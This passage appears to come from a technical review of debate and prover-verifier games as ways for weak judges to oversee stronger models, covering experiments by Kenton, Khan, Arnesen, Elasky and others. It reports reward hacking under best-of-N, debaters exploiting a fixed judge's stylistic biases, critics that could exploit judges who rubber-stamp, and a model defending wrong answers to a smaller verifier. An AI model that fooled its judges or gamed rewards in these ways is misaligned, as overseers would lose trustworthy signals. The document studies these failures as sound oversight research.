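Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4 debate general-knowledge questions before a weaker judge, Claude 2. Claude 2's answers after the debates were no better than the ones it gave on its own.

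### Nine tasks, most with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024 whether the result extended beyond stories. In three of their nine tasks, only the debaters could see a text: QuALITY; a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in which the text was an expert's explanation. In five tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw: ordinary GPQA, school and university subjects, mathematical word problems, logic puzzles, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The last task combined text with images, and the judge could see both.

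Gemini 1.5 Pro debated in the main experiment. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the consultant again had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so comparing debate with the judge's unaided answer is a harder test. The table leaves out the image task, where the difference was not significant.

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, text hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
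|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The two middle rows matter most for oversight, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. On tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro was therefore as capable as the debaters. On tasks with a hidden text, every judge did better when given the text than when given a debate about it.

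When the judge had the same information as the debaters, good arguments often failed because the judge couldn't use them. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. More skilled debaters would not fix this problem, but a better judge might, and Kenton and colleagues suggest training judges specifically to assess debates. An earlier result supports this suggestion. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates of Michael and colleagues. Its accuracy as a judge rose when it was trained to give only the correct answer, but fell when it was also trained to imitate people's reasoning.

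The link between persuasion and truth was weaker too. Stronger debaters led to somewhat higher judge accuracy on tasks with a text hidden from the judge, but on the other tasks neither debaters' ratings nor judge accuracy varied much. Keeping the best of four arguments raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but did not significantly improve judge accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues call a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. However, choosing among four samples applies little optimization pressure, and the debater's own model, not the judge, chose the best one.

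The same study also let the model choose its answer, as in open consultancy. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of image questions. In consultancy, the judge tended to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge rejected many more wrong choices but also a few more right ones.

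On questions with a hidden text, this made consultancy more accurate overall, since the consultant was usually right. But a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well its rewards would train a model. Suppose a model gives 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A judge that accepts them all is 88% accurate, but it rewards every answer equally, so the model learns nothing. A judge that accepts 78 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones is only 86% accurate, but it rewards right answers more often than wrong ones. Debate moved judges towards this second pattern.

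### A critic that can agree

In 2026 Elasky and colleagues returned to the ability gap with newer models. A proposer wrote a computer program or solved a visual logic puzzle, and a critic decided whether to agree with the answer. The judge, a weaker model than the other two, saw everything and labelled the answer right or wrong. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy.

The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, because a judge who approves nearly everything can have high accuracy if most answers are right. For each of the two labels, precision *P* is the share of answers given the label that deserve it, and recall *R* is the share of answers deserving the label that get it. Each label's F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A judge who approved every puzzle solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would have an accuracy of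 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post about the study. The first three columns of figures below give macro-F1, and the last gives the change in ordinary accuracy between consultancy and debate, in percentage points.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy change |
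|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
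| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

Debate significantly improved accuracy over consultancy in five of the eight rows. But a developer who already uses a model judge needs to know whether debate also beats showing the judge the answer alone. By that comparison, the gpt-oss models gained nothing from debate in mathematics. The proposer's defense of its answer had made the judge less accurate, and adding the critic only reversed that loss. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, debate in mathematics was worse than the answer alone. The gains in the first three rows hold against either baseline.

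On the code and logic tasks, Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the successful pairs and the rest. In the successful pairs, the critic classified answers better than the judge, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked much less after reading a critique, often just summarizing it. Because the two differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which one matters. With only five pairs, general differences in ability could also explain the results, and the researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis.

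Even the judges that gained relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues say much of the judges' behaviour was probably "rubber stamping". Deferring to the critic works while the critic is trying to be accurate, but a critic rewarded in training for winning could learn to exploit a judge that believes it.

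Where debate helped on code and logic, it did so mostly by making judges less likely to approve wrong answers. The rate of these approvals fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. This is useful for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and leaving out the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

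Readers of the online post raised two objections. One was that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly, because a judge that guesses at random scores higher if it approves half the answers than if it approves nearly all of them. Consultancy makes judges approve more answers, so debate could score better without helping judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

Elasky and colleagues checked whether different approval rates could explain the gain for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge approved 86.4% of answers after consultancy and 79% after debate. Random guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.487 and 0.498, a difference of about 0.01, while the actual difference was 0.14. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of right answers the judge approves minus the share of wrong answers it approves, which is zero for random guessing at any approval rate.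 The gain was significant in the same five rows. The difference in approval rates therefore doesn't explain the gain, although the gain looks smaller in accuracy than in macro-F1.

The reader's second objection was that a critic free to agree is not an opponent. The reader called the setup "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help, and argued that research on oversight should test real competition. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. They plan to try training in which one side gains and the other loses when the two disagree. If the two agree, neither would be rewarded, and both would be penalized if they were wrong.

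The second objection is more serious for training, because a critic trained to win, unlike the one in these experiments, would have something to gain from attacking a right answer or letting a wrong one pass. The proposed penalty also needs a judge who can tell when two stronger models have made the same mistake. The results show that a weak judge can benefit from a good second opinion, but they don't yet show that competition produces one.

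### Applying pressure to both players

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to measure the accuracy of the proposer's selected answer, which is closer to the goal of training. They chose 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could solve only some of the time. Sonnet wrote for both players. The main judge, a smaller open model called Qwen3.6-35B, had to reply yes or no, and the probability it assigned to yes was the proposer's score.

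For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer. In the longest version, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question. The researchers could then calculate the result for any amount of pressure on either player without generating more text.

The calculation starts from the end of the debate. Without rebuttals, the critic's selection comes first and favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most. The average score under that selection becomes the value of the answer. The proposer's selection then favours the answers with the highest values, meaning those that best survive criticism. If a player draws *n* times from a pool of *N* options and keeps the best draw, the option ranked *r*th from the bottom is chosen with probability

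(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above this option. The second term, which is subtracted, is the probability that every draw ranks below it. With 50 answers and ten draws, the best answer has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw, and the chance of selecting one of the top five is 65%.

Without a critic, more pressure on the proposer raised accuracy on the visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, it raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking. Adding a critic stopped this drop in accuracy, and critics helped in the same way on the formal proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

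To test whether longer transcripts explained these gains, the researchers gave a proposer without a critic as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing, however. An ordinary, unselected critique already gave nearly all the benefit. This doesn't fit well with the theory, which relies on competition to improve both players. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the proposer too weak for it to start fooling an ordinary critic. The estimates also become noisier as the selection gets stricter, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

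Results varied between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, stricter selection helped by picking critiques that gave a numerical counterexample. In one problem, a random walk starts at the centre of a tree with several branches, and the program must calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. With a weak critique that found no error in several small cases, the judge's score was 0.59. The score fell to zero with a stronger critique, which argued that the right answer for two branches of length one was 4, while the formula gives 6.

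The correct answer to that small case is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end point and four more on average to reach the other. The critique was right that the formula was wrong, but its own figure was also wrong. The judge's verdict was correct, but the example doesn't show that the judge checked the calculation. If convincing but faulty counterexamples earn the same reward as sound ones, training could teach a critic to produce faulty ones against correct answers too.

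In a follow-up comment on the post by Arcadia Alignment, one of the researchers compared two uses of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Using the same number of samples to find the most damaging critique made little difference, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore come from having several independent critiques.

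The setup may have put critics at a disadvantage. To save money, the researchers turned off Sonnet's private reasoning, so it had to look for errors while writing the critique that the judge read. It often announced a flaw, took it back and announced another, which could make the judge doubt a real flaw. The main patterns held on another 30 randomly chosen questions and with several other models, but both sets of questions were small.

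### Using debates to train the supervisor

In the experiments so far, the judge read a debate and gave a verdict. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) instead used debates to train the supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalization means training a strong model on labels from a weaker model, the supervisor, in the hope that the strong model will do better than the supervisor.

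Researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and gave it debates between copies of a stronger model as additional context. The small model then labelled new examples, and they trained the strong model on those labels. The strong model did better with this help than without it. Combining several small models also helped, because a single one had trouble using long arguments.

Here debate helped change a strong model's weights, whereas best-of-N sampling leaves the weights unchanged. But the debaters received no reward for winning, so they had no training incentive to learn how to fool the supervisor. The supervisor also needed correct labels to train on, and these may not exist for the questions debate is supposed to help with.

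### How far best-of-N predicts training

Best-of-N can only select behaviour that a model already shows sometimes, and drawing N samples makes any output at most N times as likely. If one argument in a thousand contains a trick that reliably fools the judge, best-of-16 can raise the trick's frequency to at most 1.6%.

Reinforcement learning can repeat the process, with each round of sampling starting from the higher frequency of the trick that the last update produced. If each update fully reproduced the effect of best-of-16, the limit on its frequency would rise from 1.6% to about 26% in the second round, and by the third every argument could use the trick. A judge that withstands best-of-16 could therefore still fail early in training.

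Bad results from best-of-N sampling are more informative than good ones. If accuracy already falls when a proposer keeps the best of ten answers, training against the same judge will probably exploit the same weakness. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. It may not even be necessary, because training can teach skills that rarely appear in samples. For example, Sonnet's critics often failed to work out a counterexample. Training might make them better at this, and a trained critic would then help more than the small benefit from selecting critiques suggests.

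Arcadia Alignment also relies on earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who found that accuracy changes with reward in a similar way under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning goes further along the curve. The direction of a trend under best-of-N may therefore be a better guide to the effects of training than the final accuracy. This is less clear with two players, because each player's improvement changes the other's task.

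The version of best-of-N that Khan and colleagues used missed tricks that carry over from one question to another. It also chose each argument separately, so it could find a better quotation for the current round but could not favour an argument that looked weak at first and set up a deception two rounds later.

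## Preference training: models tuned to win debates

Two early projects, one at Anthropic in 2023 and one at New York University (NYU) in 2024, went beyond best-of-N sampling by updating a model's weights to make it win debates. The debaters became more persuasive in both. Only the NYU project found that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, and the gain was small.

### Claude 2 as debater and judge

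*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes reinforcement learning with versions of Claude 2 as both debater and judge. The two-option questions came from QuALITY, and the judge couldn't see the stories they were about. Radhakrishnan used 1,586 questions for training and another 500 for testing.

Each debate lasted one turn. Two copies of the debater argued for the two options without seeing each other's arguments, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds. The judge read both arguments and gave each option a score, called a logit. The debater arguing for option A received the reward

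logit(A) − logit(B)

and its opponent received the same number with the sign reversed. This difference is the logarithm of the odds that the judge gives to A. If the judge is 80% sure of A, one debater gets log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the other gets −1.4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then updated the debater on the arguments it had written.

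In the first runs the judge stayed fixed, and the debater learned to exploit its stylistic preferences. When defending a wrong answer, the debater would say that the right one "might appear to be correct", then claim that a closer look favoured its own. Radhakrishnan then began training the judge alongside the debater. The judge learned to predict the correct answer from the question and the two arguments, and the trick stopped being a problem.

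### Whose training raised the accuracy

After 50 steps of training, the debater won more often than its earlier versions, and adding best-of-N sampling raised its rating further. The judge also improved. The table compares it with a second judge trained on the same questions but without any arguments.

| Training steps | Judge with debates | Judge without debates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
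| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Arnesen and colleagues write that this experiment failed to show a significant increase in judge accuracy. That is consistent with the 4.6-point rise in the table, which pools debaters of every strength at each stage of the judge's training. The rise therefore comes from training the judge on correct answers. When Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against the debaters' ratings, stronger debaters had no strong effect on it. Kenton and colleagues (2026) discuss this experiment together with the New York one and contrast their own reinforcement learning with DPO, but the Anthropic project had also used reinforcement learning.

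The distinction matters because debate is meant for questions without known answers. Better debaters could improve a judge's accuracy on those questions, but training the judge on known answers could help only if the skill carried over. To test whether it does, Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training a debater on a new kind of task. The post reports no such test and calls more tasks and more data the biggest need.

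The published transcripts also show that a quotation check guarantees little. In one debate, the side with the right answer attached the same genuine quotation to two different scenes. In another, the key quotation for the right answer failed the check. The check could reject a quotation for a harmless copying error, and it didn't test whether a genuine quotation supported the debater's point.

### A judge that does not simply agree

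Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed and changed only the debaters, so any rise in accuracy had to come from better debating. They needed a judge that was reliable from the start. GPT-4-Turbo had judged story debates well for Khan and colleagues, but without further tuning it had two faults.

The judge was badly calibrated, in that its stated probabilities did not match how often it was right. This matters in training because the probability is the reward. The judge also tended to agree with whoever was talking to it. Before any consultant was trained, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the experimenters assigned them the wrong answer in half the cases. With such a judge, consultancy would have looked bad even if debate had no merit of its own.

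The researchers therefore fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. They trained it to predict the human judge's verdict and confidence, not the correct answer, so roughly 10% of its training verdicts were wrong. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts in both formats. The resulting judge is the closest any of these experiments has come to the one that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

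### Two speeches in the same position

The debaters started as a version of Llama 3 8B with a context window long enough for a whole story. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 2,574 speeches, 564 written by people and the rest by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32. The researchers trained a consultant the same way on consultancy speeches.

Preference training needs pairs of speeches that differ in quality but answer the same prompt. If one speech defended the right answer and the other the wrong one, the judge's preference would partly reflect which position was easier to defend. A method called branching rollouts avoided this. One debater, the target, wrote two opening speeches while its opponent wrote one, which gave two versions of the first turn. In each version, the target again wrote two speeches and the opponent one, so the debate ended in four transcripts.

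The judge scores all four transcripts. The reward for a second speech is the judge's confidence in the target's side at the end of that transcript. The reward for an opening speech is the average of these confidences over the two transcripts that contain it. Each rollout therefore produces one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches.

With 1,252 questions and a rollout for each side, a round of data collection produced 7,512 pairs from about 10,000 verdicts.

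### The modified preference loss

Standard DPO uses only the fact that one speech is better than the other. The judge here also supplied a measure of how much better, and Arnesen and colleagues changed the method to use it. Their target for a pair of speeches *y*₀ and *y*₁, with rewards *r*₀ and *r*₁, is the probability

*P* = σ(γ*r*₀ − γ*r*₁)

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability, and γ, which they set to 7 for debate, controls how sharply a difference in reward becomes a preference.

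The model's own preference depends on how far training has moved it from the supervised model, the reference. Write π(*y*) for the probability that the current model gives to a speech, and π_ref(*y*) for the reference model's probability. The model's preference is then

*Q* = σ(β*d*), with *d* = log(π(*y*₀)/π_ref(*y*₀)) − log(π(*y*₁)/π_ref(*y*₁))

The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss resists large departures from the reference. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the two probabilities:

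loss = −*P* log *Q* − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *Q*)

This loss is smallest when *Q* equals *P*, which happens when *d* = (γ/β)(*r*₀ − *r*₁), or 14 times the difference in reward.

The main term of the loss constrains only the ratio between the two speeches' probabilities, so both speeches could become less likely. A second term, with a weight of 0.005, is meant to keep the better speech probable. However, the printed formula adds that speech's probability to the loss, so minimizing the loss would lower that probability. The intended term was probably an ordinary supervised loss.

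### One rollout worked through

Suppose the target debater writes two openings, then two versions of its second speech for each. After the first opening, the two versions leave the judge 80% and 70% confident in the debater's side. After the second, they leave the judge 56% and 54% confident. These percentages are invented, but the constants come from the experiment.

| Pair | Rewards | Target *P* | Change in relative probability at the minimum |
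|---|---|---|---|
| Opening speeches | 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.80 | 16.4 times |
| Second speeches after the first opening | 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.67 | 4.1 times |
| Second speeches after the second opening | 0.56 and 0.54 | 0.53 | 1.3 times |

The rewards of the two opening speeches differ by 0.20, so the target is σ(7 × 0.20) = σ(1.4), or 0.80. Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so *d* is 0, *Q* is 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. Gradient descent then makes the first opening more likely relative to the second. The loss reaches its minimum of about 0.50 when *d* is 2.8, where the first opening is e^2.8, or 16.4, times more likely relative to the second than it was under the reference model.

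Standard DPO would set *P* to 1 in all three rows. It would push as hard on the last pair, where the judge barely had a preference, as on the first, and no finite value of *d* would minimize its loss. In a trial with one round of training, debaters trained with the modified loss clearly beat those trained with standard DPO. The researchers also tried the log-odds and the logarithm of the judge's confidence as rewards, but debaters trained on these won only 42% and 41% of debates against one trained on the plain confidence. They chose the reward by win rate, which a developer could measure without an answer key.

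The debaters were trained with self-play DPO, not online reinforcement learning. The researchers collected a batch of debates from the supervised model and trained on it, collected a second batch from the resulting debater, and then trained again from the supervised model on both batches. The model therefore had only one chance to build on what it had learned, whereas online training gives it one at every update. A judge that remains reliable against debaters trained this way has passed a harder test than best-of-N, but a much easier one than thousands of online updates.

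### Results on 433 questions

Training made the models more persuasive. Based on tournament ratings, the supervised debater would win 31% of debates against an average checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some point in training), and the fully trained debater would win 67%. In direct matches, the fully trained debater beat the supervised one 82.5% of the time.

Arnesen and colleagues measured judge accuracy by having each checkpoint debate a copy of itself on 433 hard QuALITY questions. The judge was about four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the supervised one. The reported p-value is below one in a million, but four points is only about 17 questions, too few for such a value if each of the two checkpoints debated each question once. The p-value was presumably calculated from the trend across all checkpoints. Since these shared the same questions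 and came from the same training run, it provides little evidence about whether a second run would show the same gain.

For consultants, accuracy showed no trend. The judge sided with the supervised consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one 50% of the time (the paper also gives 52%). The first figure may be low because the judge had learned from human and GPT-4-Turbo consultants and was less likely to accept the small model's speeches.

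Accuracy stayed flat even though the judge accepted more wrong answers, because it also accepted more right ones. If accuracy was 68%, its average over all checkpoints, at both the start and end of training, the judge's agreement with right consultants rose from 54% to 68%, and its agreement with wrong ones almost doubled, from 18% to 32%. The rise in accepted wrong answers fits what Wen and colleagues found when they trained models on human approval, although here the rise in accepted right answers offset it.

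### Two cases without a debate

In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge sees both sides, can compare them directly, and reads speeches by models that trained against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences with two new baselines.

In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer, the judge reads the two cases separately, and the experimenter averages the results. Suppose the judge assigns the right answer a 70% probability after reading the case for it, and the wrong answer a 60% probability after reading the case for that one. The second verdict is wrong on its own, but it implies a 40% probability for the right answer. The average of 70% and 40% is 55%, so the combined verdict is correct. Averaging removes the effect of a judge's tendency to trust all consultants too much or too little.

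In double consultancy, the judge reads the two cases side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's. Both baselines use the same model, which was trained only to win single consultancies. The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over all checkpoints. A question counts as easy if the supervised debater picked the right answer when allowed to choose which one to defend. It did so for 66% of the questions.

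| What the judge reads | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points, but seven of those points don't require debate. Hearing a case for each side adds four points, and putting the cases next to each other adds three. Debate's remaining two-point lead over double consultancy comes almost entirely from the hard questions. Earlier comparisons between debate and single consultancy, including those by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, combined all three effects.

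### Rebuttals added little

In the original argument for debate, a liar loses because the opponent can expose the lie. Little of that seems to have happened here. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate debaters for one-turn debates, in which neither side can respond to the other, and the judge was as accurate with those as with two-turn debates. They note that Khan and colleagues and the 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from extra rounds.

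Either the debaters rebutted badly or the judge did not use their rebuttals. One published debate, about why a family in a story is travelling, gives some support to the first explanation. Each debater opens its second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, then mostly adds evidence for its own answer. A judge who cannot read the story cannot tell which accusation is fair.

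The judge may also be part of the problem. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found that debates between current models corrected people's mistakes, while some weaker model judges got worse, so human judges might have gained more from the second speeches. Nobody has run the one-turn and two-turn versions of this experiment with human judges.

Rebuttal may add little on questions about stories, because the two answers are fixed in advance and the best way to defend one is usually to quote the passage that supports it. Rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference on the code and logic problems that Elasky and colleagues used either, but there the critic's first statement already responded to a particular solution, often with a counterexample that the judge could check. That experiment therefore suggests that one round of criticism is enough. Reinforcement learning may also make a further exchange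 more valuable. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge in 2026, reward hacking set in sooner, and an extra round of debate made up for it.

### What an opponent changes in training

Training against an opponent might explain debate's remaining lead if rebuttals don't. One-turn debates are the cleanest test of this because, in both debate and double consultancy, the judge sees two speeches, each written without access to the other. The only difference is in training, where a debater's reward depended on a verdict on both speeches and a consultant's depended on a verdict on its own speech alone.

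At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with debate and consultancy models. From halfway through, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. Accuracy with one-turn consultants also rose slightly over training, but not significantly. The gap between debate and consultancy is the study's best evidence that the debate reward itself teaches something useful, but longer consultancy training might have closed it, since the difference from the last consultancy checkpoint was not significant.

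Training also changed the debater's and consultant's speeches differently. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the supervised one, while the trained consultant quoted 70% less, although that drop was barely significant. Almost all (98%) of what the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker when the judge can see a well-supported one beside it, so debaters learn to present evidence while consultants can rely on repetition.

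They also had an untuned GPT-4o judge the same models. Across checkpoints, debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The researchers take this as a sign that debaters had learned arguments that persuade judges in general, while consultants had learned what worked on one judge. The gap may be exaggerated, because consultants' win rates varied much less (from 36% to about 50%, against 31% to 67% for debaters), and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. Two judges from the same company may also share weaknesses, so an argument that persuades both may still be unsound.

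The Anthropic experiment is evidence that an opponent is not enough to discourage tricks. Its debaters learned the "first glance" opening even though the judge also saw an opposing argument during training. In both projects, the judge had special training by the time the results looked good, on correct answers in one and on human verdicts in the other. That training may have done as much as the opponent to keep tricks from working.

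More quotation could account for much of the accuracy gain, as it may have in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. In the New York project, quotation nearly doubled and accuracy rose. In the Anthropic runs, the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training, and accuracy did not clearly rise with debater strength. The two projects differed in too many other ways to show that quotation caused the difference, but the results fit the view of Elasky and colleagues that some gains in hidden-text experiments come from retrieving evidence and not from better checking. When the judge can read a mathematics problem in full, debaters have no comparable hidden evidence to retrieve.

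### A more accurate judge, but no test of the model's answers

The New York result comes from one kind of question, with an eight-billion-parameter debater and a judge that was the stronger model but lacked the debater's access to the story. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that an information gap may be a poor substitute for a gap in reasoning, and that stronger debaters might find ways to confuse the judge that theirs did not.

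The design also did not train the model to prefer true answers, which is the purpose of using debate as a training method. Experimenters assigned each debater its answer, and every preference pair compared two speeches for the same answer. Half the pairs therefore taught the model to argue better for a false answer. Judge accuracy rose, but the study did not measure whether the trained model would give better answers itself.

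On hard questions, the supervised debater would have chosen the wrong answer every time, but after a debate the judge chose the right one 65.7% of the time. This suggests that the model could have learned to favour right answers, since a reward based on such verdicts would push it towards the truth more often than away from it. But the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, a much more capable model, and a judge weaker than the debater might not correct it as often.

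Julian Michael, who co-authored the study, said in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the experiments so far showed the supervisor could become more accurate, whereas the goal was to train models that were more accurate themselves. He thought current models were not very good at either judging or debating, and expected debate to need human feedback on the scale that companies already use for RLHF.

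He also raised a problem with letting debaters choose their own answers. Both may be wrong, and it isn't clear how the judge should then choose between them so that the model improves. This problem didn't arise in the QuALITY experiments, because one debater was always assigned the right answer.

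## How prover-verifier training works

In the prover-verifier training that OpenAI developed in 2024, a large model, the prover, writes a solution to a math problem, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores it. The prover chooses its own answer, whereas the debaters in the New York experiment learned to argue for answers that the experimenters had assigned. The prover gets the highest reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores as convincing. The verifier also trains on wrong solutions that earlier verifiers scored as convincing.

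### Proofs for a weaker checker

The game comes from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In these proofs, a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The verifier has little computing power and no reason to trust the prover, so it must check what the prover sends.

Suppose the question is whether some of the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 add up to 9. Finding such a set can take a very long time when the list is long. But if the prover sends 4 and 5, the verifier only has to add them. If the target is 30, no set works, so a verifier that always does the addition will reject whatever the prover sends.

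A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the true answer is yes. It is sound if no prover can convince it when the true answer is no. In practice both properties allow for some error. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, write them as

- completeness: if the answer is yes, P(accept) ≥ 1 − ε_c
- soundness: if the answer is no, P(reject) ≥ 1 − ε_s, for any prover

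with ε_c + ε_s < 1. A verifier that ignored the prover and accepted at random with probability *p* would have errors of 1 − *p* and *p*. These add up to exactly 1, so the last condition rules out guessing.

Soundness is hard to test because it must hold against every possible prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, and 18 of 198 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence. Another prover strategy might succeed more often, so the study does not treat either rate as an estimate of the soundness error.

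### A game between two networks

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains neural networks as prover and verifier. The prover sends the verifier one message and gets no reply. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the true answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the true answer is. The two therefore have the same goal when the true answer is yes and opposite goals when it is no.

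In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small grid of red and blue pixels contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when there was one, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch. The verifier learned to check whether there was a plus at that location.

High accuracy during training can be misleading, because the verifier may have learned to recognize some pattern in the prover's messages instead of checking the evidence. To test for this, the researchers then froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. The verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" verdicts that are right, stayed at 100%. It was 99% when an optimizer searched directly for messages that would fool the verifier. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover had zero precision in both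 tests.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

The result of such a game depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, anticipating the best response that the other player (the follower) will choose.

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differed in who commits first and in when the players see the problem. For each version, they asked whether reaching an equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound proof system. This was true of only two versions, and in both the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem.

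The other orders fail in different ways. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy, in theory it can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that problem, and learn nothing about checking. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier would use any information to detect the "no" cases. If both commit at once, a verifier that ignores the prover can be part of a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can establish communication on its own.

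A verifier that commits first has to choose a rule that still works when the prover tries to exploit it. In the example with the numbers, the verifier could accept any message that sounds confident, but the prover's best response would be to sound confident even when no set adds up to the target. If the verifier commits to adding up the numbers it receives, the prover's best response is to send a correct set whenever one exists.

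Predicting how the follower will respond to each change by the leader takes a lot of computation, so in their experiments Anil and colleagues alternated ordinary gradient updates for the two players. This method searches for a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium with the verifier as leader is also a Nash equilibrium, but not the other way round. The tests with a frozen verifier were partly meant to check which kind training had found.

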